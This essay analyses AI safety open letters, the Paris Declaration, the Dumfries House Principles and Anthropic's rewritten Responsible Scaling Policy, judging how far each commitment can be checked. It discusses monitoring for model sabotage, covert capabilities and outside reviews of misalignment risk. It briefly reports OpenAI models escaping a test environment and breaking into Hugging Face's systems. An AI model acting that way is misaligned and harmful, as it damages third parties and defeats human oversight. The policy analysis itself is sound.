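In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The letter was unusually precise for an open letter because it specified a minimum length for the pause and a threshold for the systems it covered. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the people running the leading labs did not.

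No general pause followed. In May, Google announced that it was already training its Gemini model. The same month, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Altman had not signed the letter and had criticised it in April for lacking technical nuance, so OpenAI apparently had its own reasons for what looked like compliance. Judging the letter by what labs did would still credit it with OpenAI's decision.

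Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the letter, and critics called this hypocrisy. The charge is hard to prove from the letter's wording. xAI released its first model in November 2023, after the proposed six-month pause would have ended, and by the company's own figures the model was weaker than GPT-4. Musk had also never promised that xAI would hold back if other labs carried on. Setting up a competitor while asking everyone to stop invites suspicion, but his signature gave critics no commitment to enforce.

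In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement doesn't specify who should make this a priority or what they should do.

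All three companies have since released a series of much more capable models. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-minded developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. This position is coherent and compatible with the statement, but it is also very convenient for an AI company because it could justify almost any pace of development. To test it, an outsider would need to know at what point the company would stop, which is a matter for its safety framework to cover.

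Five weeks after the statement, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI. That promise was much closer to what treating the risk as a priority would involve, and much harder to keep.

### What company leaders will sign

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The statement did not specify who should impose the ban, though only governments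 could.

Development continued, and by June 2026 Anthropic reported that its models were writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. The institute also kept organising, and in March 2026 *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) announced a further set of principles, this time from conservative, progressive and civil society groups.

A venture capitalist started the open letter "Build AI for a Better Future" in March 2024, and OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce signed it as companies. They called on everyone to build, deploy and use AI to improve people's lives. An AI company can claim to do this by selling its products. VentureBeat's *Why the open letter to build AI for a better future* criticised the text as vague and short on context.

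The companies signed a letter that required no sacrifice from them, and their leaders signed a one-sentence statement that required little. The same leaders did not sign two texts that would have stopped part of their work. Four texts are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if people avoid signing commitments they would have to carry out.

### Pacing the Frontier

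The letter published on July 28, 2026 was different because so many of its signatories worked for the companies it concerned. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces its full text. The employees warn that AI research may soon be automated, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They say that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop such tools.

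Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Signatories could therefore keep training models without being inconsistent. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself.

The list grew from 1,134 names on the first day to 1,386 by November. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), on GitHub, contains a saved copy of the early list, with 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed by that evening. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the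 letter had much more support among company leaders than the percentages reflect. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed.

Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous. They may have had good reason to fear for their jobs, and anonymity does no harm in a letter meant to show how widespread a worry is. But it would make a promise useless for accountability, because nobody can ask an anonymous person to explain whether they kept it.

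OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition. Neither said what it would contribute or when.

One company's existing promise might have given the employees a more pointed question to ask. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several outside experts told Fortune that this may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. According to Nolan, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had reached that threshold. It said it had deactivated the unreleased model, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows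 for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. A reporter can ask OpenAI whether this was the pause it had pledged, but the letter provides no basis for a comparable question about any company.

Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on how the armed forces could use their AI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* quotes the letter's argument that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Engadget also reported that Altman had told staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted that both companies were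 reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signatories promised nothing here either, but they had made a request of two named companies and could compare Altman's answer with any contract OpenAI later signed.

### Is follow-through the right test?

People who organise open letters can fairly object that they want to change what the public and governments think, so their letters shouldn't be judged by whether the signatories do what they ask for themselves. The example of the six companies also supports asking a government for help. If each company loses by acting alone, an employee who wants all of them to act has good reason to turn to a government that can bind them all. One OpenAI signatory, posting as viemccoy, praised the July letter for asking the government to do what the labs could not do alone.

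A fairer test is whether opinion or policy changed. Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) argued that signatures would not change the course of the leading companies, which had raised enormous sums to build AI faster. That was right about the companies, but the 2023 texts did reach politicians. In April 2023 a group of European lawmakers working on the EU's AI Act responded to the pause letter by calling for a world summit on AI. Britain announced such a summit in June, eight days after the extinction statement, and held it in November. Between those dates, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in a speech to the European Parliament.

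This is good evidence that the texts were read, but weaker evidence that they changed what governments did, because ChatGPT had appeared only months earlier and politicians would have been talking about AI anyway. If the letters did help bring about that first summit, they deserve some credit for the commitments that came out of the second, in Seoul, even though the letters themselves contained no promises.

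A similar appeal followed the July 2026 letter within six weeks. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws argued that coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The heads of some companies also called for a slowdown that month. The wording suggests that the employees' letter had an influence, but the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed many of the same people a week before the letter appeared, and no one can separate the two effects.

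The employees had asked the government to act because companies could not slow down alone. The state lawmakers then asked the companies to act together. Both public requests are reasonable, but each leaves the first move to someone else, much as bystanders assume that another person will call for help.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, had a different complaint about the July letter. He thought that it played down the danger, and that readers could take "address emerging risks" to mean today's security problems while signatories had in mind AI replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because a blunter letter would have lost signatures. The ambiguity is sensible if the aim is to show broad concern, but it makes it harder to establish later what the signatories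 agreed to.

### Four letters in four months

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the July letter with three others that appeared by October. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. The initiative co-leads the project behind the human rights letter, so it has an interest in how the four letters fit together.

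| Letter | Who signed | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier (July) | 1,386 employees of frontier developers | Tools for slowing AI development, with US support |
| Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators (September) | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives | Conditions for credible outside evaluation |
| Trust Needs Evidence (October) | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and government representatives | Independent evaluation that is comparable across countries |
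| Centering Human Rights in AI Governance (October) | 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mostly from outside the West | Inclusive, rights-centred oversight |

All four letters respond to the speed of AI development and treat independent oversight as essential. All but the employees' letter also call for shared standards. Pielemeier finds that the organisers worked independently at about the same time, that relatively few people signed more than one letter, and that the letters' priorities differ. In Pielemeier's view, this reveals a "critical lack of stakeholder coordination and coherence".

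The four documents also agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests. The employees present stronger oversight as one of several things the world might do with extra time, while the evaluators write only about oversight. The human rights letter also covers how competition between companies and countries worsens social and economic inequality, which a slowdown would not necessarily fix. A government could agree with all four documents and still not know what to do first.

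None of the demands Pielemeier describes is a promise by a signatory about their own conduct, though many signatories could have made one. An evaluator could have promised to refuse any contract that fell short of the minimum conditions, and a company employee could have promised to resign if a certain threshold was crossed. Keeping such promises would require personal sacrifice, and letters that included them would probably have had far fewer signatures.

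### The Paris Declaration

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on November 9, 2026, contains promises. The Government of the Netherlands published the full text the next day. The governments that signed are those of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, the United States and China did not sign.

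The opening paragraphs fit the definition of a collective commitment very well. The signatories call protecting citizens, businesses and institutions "our collective responsibility" and say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The second claim is true, but not every task is shared. A company needs no help to disclose what its own model can do. Further down, the signatories affirm that each actor is responsible according to its role, and some of the duties that follow are much closer to a parallel commitment.

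| Duty | Who owes it | Could an outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers of frontier models | Yes, if a company released a model and disclosed nothing |
| Be able to shut down models within their control, including in training | Developers of frontier models | Only with access to the company's systems |
| Support testing by independent evaluators | Developers of frontier models | Hardly, since it applies only "where appropriate" |
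| Offer whistleblowers secure, confidential channels | Policy makers | Yes, in principle, but there is no deadline |
| Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format | "We" | Not before a format exists, and each signatory can decide what is sensitive |
| Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management | Policy makers, researchers and developers together | No |

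Outsiders would have the best chance of proving a breach of the disclosure duty. If OpenAI released a frontier model and published nothing about its risks, a critic could cite the declaration against it. But a company that published a single page with little detail, or waited three months to publish, would have a defence. This was the issue in the dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the drafters in Paris did not settle it, because they set no deadline or minimum content for disclosures.

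The shutdown duty is more interesting because it is new and fairly specific. The Seoul text required companies to decide in advance when they would not develop or deploy a model. The declaration also requires them to build the means of stopping one, even during internal use. An outside evaluator with access to a company's systems could check this in an afternoon by asking for a demonstration, but the declaration gives no evaluator that right. The duty also covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

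Who owes these duties is somewhat unclear. Synthesia makes video-generation tools and Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's models, so both could reasonably say they are not "developers of frontier models". Researchers are supposed to help establish the common framework, but no research institution signed.

Other passages use softer verbs. Developers "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards from models and "recognize" the importance of monitoring and internal testing. They also commit to "working on" a clear governance structure, which a company can do without ever finishing one. The signatories jointly promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize. This promise adds little where such standards are already law and has no content yet where none exist.

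The declaration cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for cooperation. One of its signatories, Mistral, had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul when the Future of Life Institute checked in June. Signing in Paris did not require Mistral to explain why. The declaration was signed less than four weeks ago, so it is too early to say whether any company has acted because of it.

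### The Dumfries House Principles

On December 4 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, published ten principles for AI. They came out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI leaders in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reported that Ditchley developed the text after the meeting in confidential talks with participants.

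It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites a BBC report for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, but *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles carry no such list. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), refers to "participants" from those companies and Amazon who contributed to developing the text, and quotes OpenAI's George Osborne welcoming the principles. Helping to draft the principles or welcoming them does not amount to accepting a duty under them, and a company that later faced criticism could say so.

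A second difficulty is that none of the ten headings listed in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) has a company as its grammatical subject. In five the subject is AI, which "must serve human beings and the environment" and "should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". Others concern prudence, power, accountability, and benefits and burdens. The first, that AI is an essential engine of human progress, is not a duty. LaCasse restates the heading on safe and honest AI as saying that developers *will* build such models. Many readers would understand it that way, but that is a considerably stronger promise than the heading contains.

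The text under the headings does mention developers, saying that they must address the technology's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). A developer could not show that it had finished doing this, and its critics would struggle to show that it had not begun.

Nobody is responsible for checking whether the principles are followed. Ditchley says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and offers them as "human values and limits against which we might judge our choices". If "we" includes the companies, they would be judging themselves, whereas Bovens's definition of accountability requires someone else to judge them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter in 2023, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting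 as though they alone decide what happens.

Thesis9 makes the best case for open letters and joint declarations. Critics now have a public text to quote, so if a company that welcomed it later removed any route to a human appeal, they could more easily show that its conduct contradicted its words. The most concrete item reported so far is that people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in a decision that affects them very seriously, in fields that include education, health, security and justice. But the organisation making such a decision will usually be a hospital, a court or a school that has bought an AI system. A patient with nobody to appeal to could complain to the hospital, but the company that built the model could truthfully answer that the decision was not its own.

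## Anthropic's 2026 split between its own duties and industry recommendations

Unlike the open letters, which asked others to act from the start, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in 2023 as a list of duties for Anthropic alone. On February 24, 2026, the company rewrote it and turned the most demanding duties into recommendations for the whole industry. This case comes closer than the others to isolating how naming one company, rather than the whole industry, affects accountability.

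### What the policy promised from 2023

The policy matched dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards that Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, if a model could give serious help with biological weapons, Anthropic had to have the ASL-3 safeguards in place. If it could not do so in time, it had to pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection.

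Anthropic put an exception to the promise in a footnote. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, greatly widened it. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to act. The promise was then conditional, but many readers still thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

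The promise seems to have had some effect while it stood. In its post on the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

That is the company's own account of why it acted. But the policy was also specific enough for Anthropic to identify its own failure to meet it. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months.

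### One safeguard before and after

Model weights are valuable enough that governments may try to steal them. The research organisation RAND has a five-level security scale, and a company at level 4 should be able to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic's old policy called for roughly level 4 security, under the name "ASL-4 security standard", once its models became dangerous enough.

| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
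|---|---|---|
| Who should have security at about RAND level 4 | Anthropic | "A frontier developer" |
| What Anthropic itself promises | To reach that security or pause | To keep its ASL-3 security and research stronger methods |
| How rivals' conduct matters | Anthropic may do less if a rival is careless | Anthropic must do more if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful |
| What follows if Anthropic falls short of level 4 | A pause, unless the exception applies | A public account of the gap |

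Anthropic is open about the change in its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), writing of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

If an Anthropic model could double the pace of AI progress in 2027, and a competent foreign intelligence service could steal its weights, a critic could have said under the old policy that Anthropic had promised to prevent this or stop. Under the new policy, the critic could say only that Anthropic had not met a standard it recommends to everybody, because the company would have kept its own promises if it did its research and published the gap.

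Anthropic has not announced that any model has reached this point, so neither version of the duty has been tested in practice. The rewrite changed what critics can hold Anthropic to, but no evidence yet shows that it changed how well Anthropic guards its model weights.

### What Anthropic still promises on its own

Version 3.0 covers four dangers: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types that could be far worse than COVID-19, sabotage by AI systems with wide access, and AI that automates research. For each, Anthropic gives its own plan alongside its recommendation for the industry.

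Anthropic's firmest promise is to keep its protections against the known weapons at least as strong as its ASL-3 set, including the classifiers, whatever competitors do. On sabotage, it mainly promises to report what its models can do and how it monitors them. On automated research, it promises several projects, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for misconduct by staff or models.

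The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* turns such plans into public goals. Anthropic calls them "ambitious yet achievable" but not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. On April 2, five weeks after the rewrite, it announced that it had met two of them by launching its research projects on stronger security and finishing an internal report on how changing the length of time it keeps user data would affect its safeguards. Both goals were easy to declare met, since the research projects only had to be started and outsiders cannot read the report. Anthropic then replaced the research goal with more detailed ones, which should be more informative.

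Anthropic is more likely to follow through on publishing a *Risk Report* every three to six months. In each one, it must assess the dangers of all its public models and some internal ones, and explain why it went ahead with them. The first appeared with the new policy in February. The second came out on August 14, just within six months, and anyone can confirm that Anthropic met this deadline.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether its model is highly capable. Its chief executive, its board, the officer in charge of the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (outside trustees with a say in choosing the board) can decide that the redactions are that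 extensive.

The policy also contains promises about how Anthropic runs itself. Staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns, a practice that embarrassed OpenAI in 2024. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The review does not cover outcomes, a gap it shares with Responsible Care's certification.

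### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April 2 and July 8, and some changes made it stricter. Since late April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. The current version, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also requires the company to disclose each redaction in a public report.

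Another July change weakened a check inside the company. Under version 3.0, all staff with ordinary clearance could read the complete reports, which Anthropic presented as a safeguard against excessive redaction. Now Anthropic must show the complete version to at least 200 employees, and the rest get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because it is growing and some of the material is extremely sensitive, which is sensible, but fewer people can now object to what is redacted.

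The definition of a highly capable model changed twice. In April, Anthropic clarified that AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just the productivity of researchers. In July, it ruled out cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools only bring it back to normal, the model does not meet the threshold even though the tools have doubled the pace. A model can also qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost.

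Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace does not suggest this. The argument is reasonable, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach just as Anthropic's models were approaching it, and only Anthropic had to agree to it.

### The case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, and Anthropic have both defended it by pointing out that the policy was always open to revision. Anthropic did call it a living document from early on. But any company can revise a voluntary promise. For accountability, it matters how much the company stands to lose by doing so, and Anthropic had more to lose because it had let the public believe it would stop. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

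A better argument is that the old duties distorted the company's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, Anthropic might have had to pause for a long time, so staff had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky felt this pressure but did not think it had led to any unreasonable decisions.

If the argument is right, Anthropic should have become more candid once it removed the penalty. The August report offers some support for this. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed. That candour is welcome, but the classifiers are part of the protection Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its rivals do, so it may have fallen short of its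 firmest promise without knowing.

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that it would lose, among other things, its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company concedes that it has not yet been in that position.

The argument is stronger for pausing than for security. Guarding its weights protects Anthropic's own model from theft whatever rivals do, though a thief might steal a similar model elsewhere. To illustrate how hard the higher safeguards become, Anthropic also cites RAND's finding that level 5 security is "currently not possible". But the recommendation that replaced Anthropic's duty calls for about level 4, so the finding does not show that the old duty was impossible.

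### Did Anthropic drop a duty as it came due?

The critics' best evidence is the timing. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explaining how the company had reduced them. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only the much higher one, which concerned doubling the pace of progress.

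Anthropic had made a similar change in May 2025, the month it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the dangers at that level did not depend much on employees stealing a model.

Still, the duty closest to falling due in 2026 was to write an argument, which is far less demanding than a pause or defences against foreign governments. Anthropic also kept doing much of the work. On February 10 it published a report on the sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and the later Risk Reports cover the same subject. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025, before Anthropic had even activated the ASL-3 safeguards, so Opus 4.6 cannot have been the original reason.

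Anthropic arguably dropped its most demanding duties before they applied. The company more or less agrees, writing that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". This was more honest than waiting for a model to reach those levels, but it also meant nobody would find out whether Anthropic would have paused.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They compare three options Anthropic had. The first was to keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would only let less careful developers take the lead. The second was to keep the promise and use the exception later, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the danger from other developers' models. The third, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency.

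The comparison is persuasive about honesty, but it understates the temptation for Anthropic to justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors. Anthropic now has to explain the comparison with competitors in a Risk Report and get approval from its board and the Trust if the argument plays a major role. These are real checks, but the temptation remains because Anthropic can still make the argument.

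Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on a rival, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They suspect that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added reporting.

The argument was still going in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the abandoned promise to slow or stop among reasons to doubt Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei replied by defending the change as necessary flexibility and naming costly things Anthropic had done for safety, including strict biological filtering and delaying its Mythos model. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a run of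 incidents.

These examples show that a company can be cautious without having promised to be. They are less reassuring about the next decision, because Anthropic could have released Mythos immediately without breaking any promise to pause.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy lists the conditions under which Anthropic would still delay. They apply once it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model.

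| Anthropic's situation | Duty to delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every close competitor has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, until it matches their safety |
| At least one close competitor is careless, or its safety is unclear | None |

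The appendix does not include the last row, which follows from the other two. It describes the most likely situation in a close race. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, and each has an independent 70% chance of providing strong evidence that it is careful. The chance that all four would do so is only 24%. In the other 76% of cases, at least one rival would be opaque or careless, which would be enough to release Anthropic from the duty.

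Under another clause, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a "significant effort" to match it but need not delay anything. Since April, the appendix has also included a line that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This may be sincere, but Anthropic could comply by briefly considering a pause and rejecting it.

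OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

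OpenAI's provision is closer to Anthropic's old exception than to its new appendix. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place unless it can confirm that a rival was careless, whereas Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it can confirm that its rivals were careful. The difference matters most when nobody is sure what a competitor has done, which will often be the case. OpenAI's duty is therefore stronger as written, although OpenAI can rewrite it as easily as Anthropic can rewrite its own.

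Google made a similar change a year before Anthropic, when it presented some safeguards in its February 2025 framework as recommendations for the whole industry. The framework warned about depending on other developers but did not specify how many, or what evidence Google would need. Anthropic's change attracted more attention because Anthropic had promised more.

In all these cases the company decides whether the condition holds. At OpenAI, the leadership decides, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide, and the board and the Trust also take part if the comparison with rivals is important enough. The decision-makers would be judging competitors whose unreleased models they cannot inspect, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic says in the appendix that it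 will often lack the information and have to use its "best judgment". An outside body with access to every developer could decide more credibly, but none has that role.

### What METR could confirm

Since Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, much depends on whether outsiders can trust its reports. METR had tried out the reviewing role before August, in two reviews that Anthropic's policy did not require. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, after Anthropic shared an unredacted copy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the first Risk Report. Both times, METR assessed the original report and then a set of changes it expected Anthropic to publish, so the reviews probably helped improve the reports.

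Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as low. On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low. They reached this view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and how it had trained the models.

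They could not confirm that the models were free of dangerous goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had cut from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on the part of its argument that is most likely to stop being true. The first claim about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation the report lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. The claim becomes harder to defend with each new model, and METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 cannot be assumed to apply to their successors.

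Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. They could test the reasoning and compare it with what the public saw, but they could not check the facts against the company's records. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers still have to rely partly on Anthropic's restraint, whereas under the full process in its policy a reviewer could publish anything except confidential information. The reviewers expected different terms in future, after Anthropic's September promise of closer access for outside evaluators.

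METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, and the public saw less of the evidence. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and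 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was probably true, but it left out how close the decision was. A finding that AI had doubled the pace of progress could have classed the models as "highly capable". The appendix on competitors would then have applied, and an outside review would have been compulsory if the redactions were significant. Anthropic may have just been summarising a complicated estimate. But the rewrite was supposed to relieve this sort of pressure on its judgement, and the pressure remains wherever a threshold still has consequences.

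Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is legitimate, since details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss, but the public cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

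The new reporting duties are only partly verifiable. Anyone can check whether a report appeared on time, and a reviewer with the private version can tell whether the public one is misleading, as METR did. Verifying that the risk is low is harder because, as Cotra argues, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic ran its tests and reported them accurately without knowing whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model.

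## September 2026: an outside-evaluator promise and the White House accord

METR's reviewers expected better terms from Anthropic because of a promise Dario Amodei made in September 2026. That month, Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders said within a few days of each other that AI development needed to slow down. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about the danger to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and both had signed a safety accord with President Trump and four other companies. Each company made an individual and a parallel commitment on outside scrutiny within weeks, so the two commitments are easier to compare than promises from different companies or years.

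### What Amodei promised alone and what he left to others

Some steps in Amodei's plan for slowing down need more parties to agree than others. A company can give evaluators access without anyone else's agreement. Under the plan, each frontier company would give independent teams offices, access badges and company laptops so they could monitor its safety practices from inside. Anthropic committed to this step "unilaterally".

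For the next step, Amodei hoped that the leading companies, with help from the United States and other democracies, would establish common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The last step also needs authoritarian governments, and Amodei acknowledged that getting China to cooperate would be difficult. He thought an agreement to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that can develop better versions of themselves would be the hardest.

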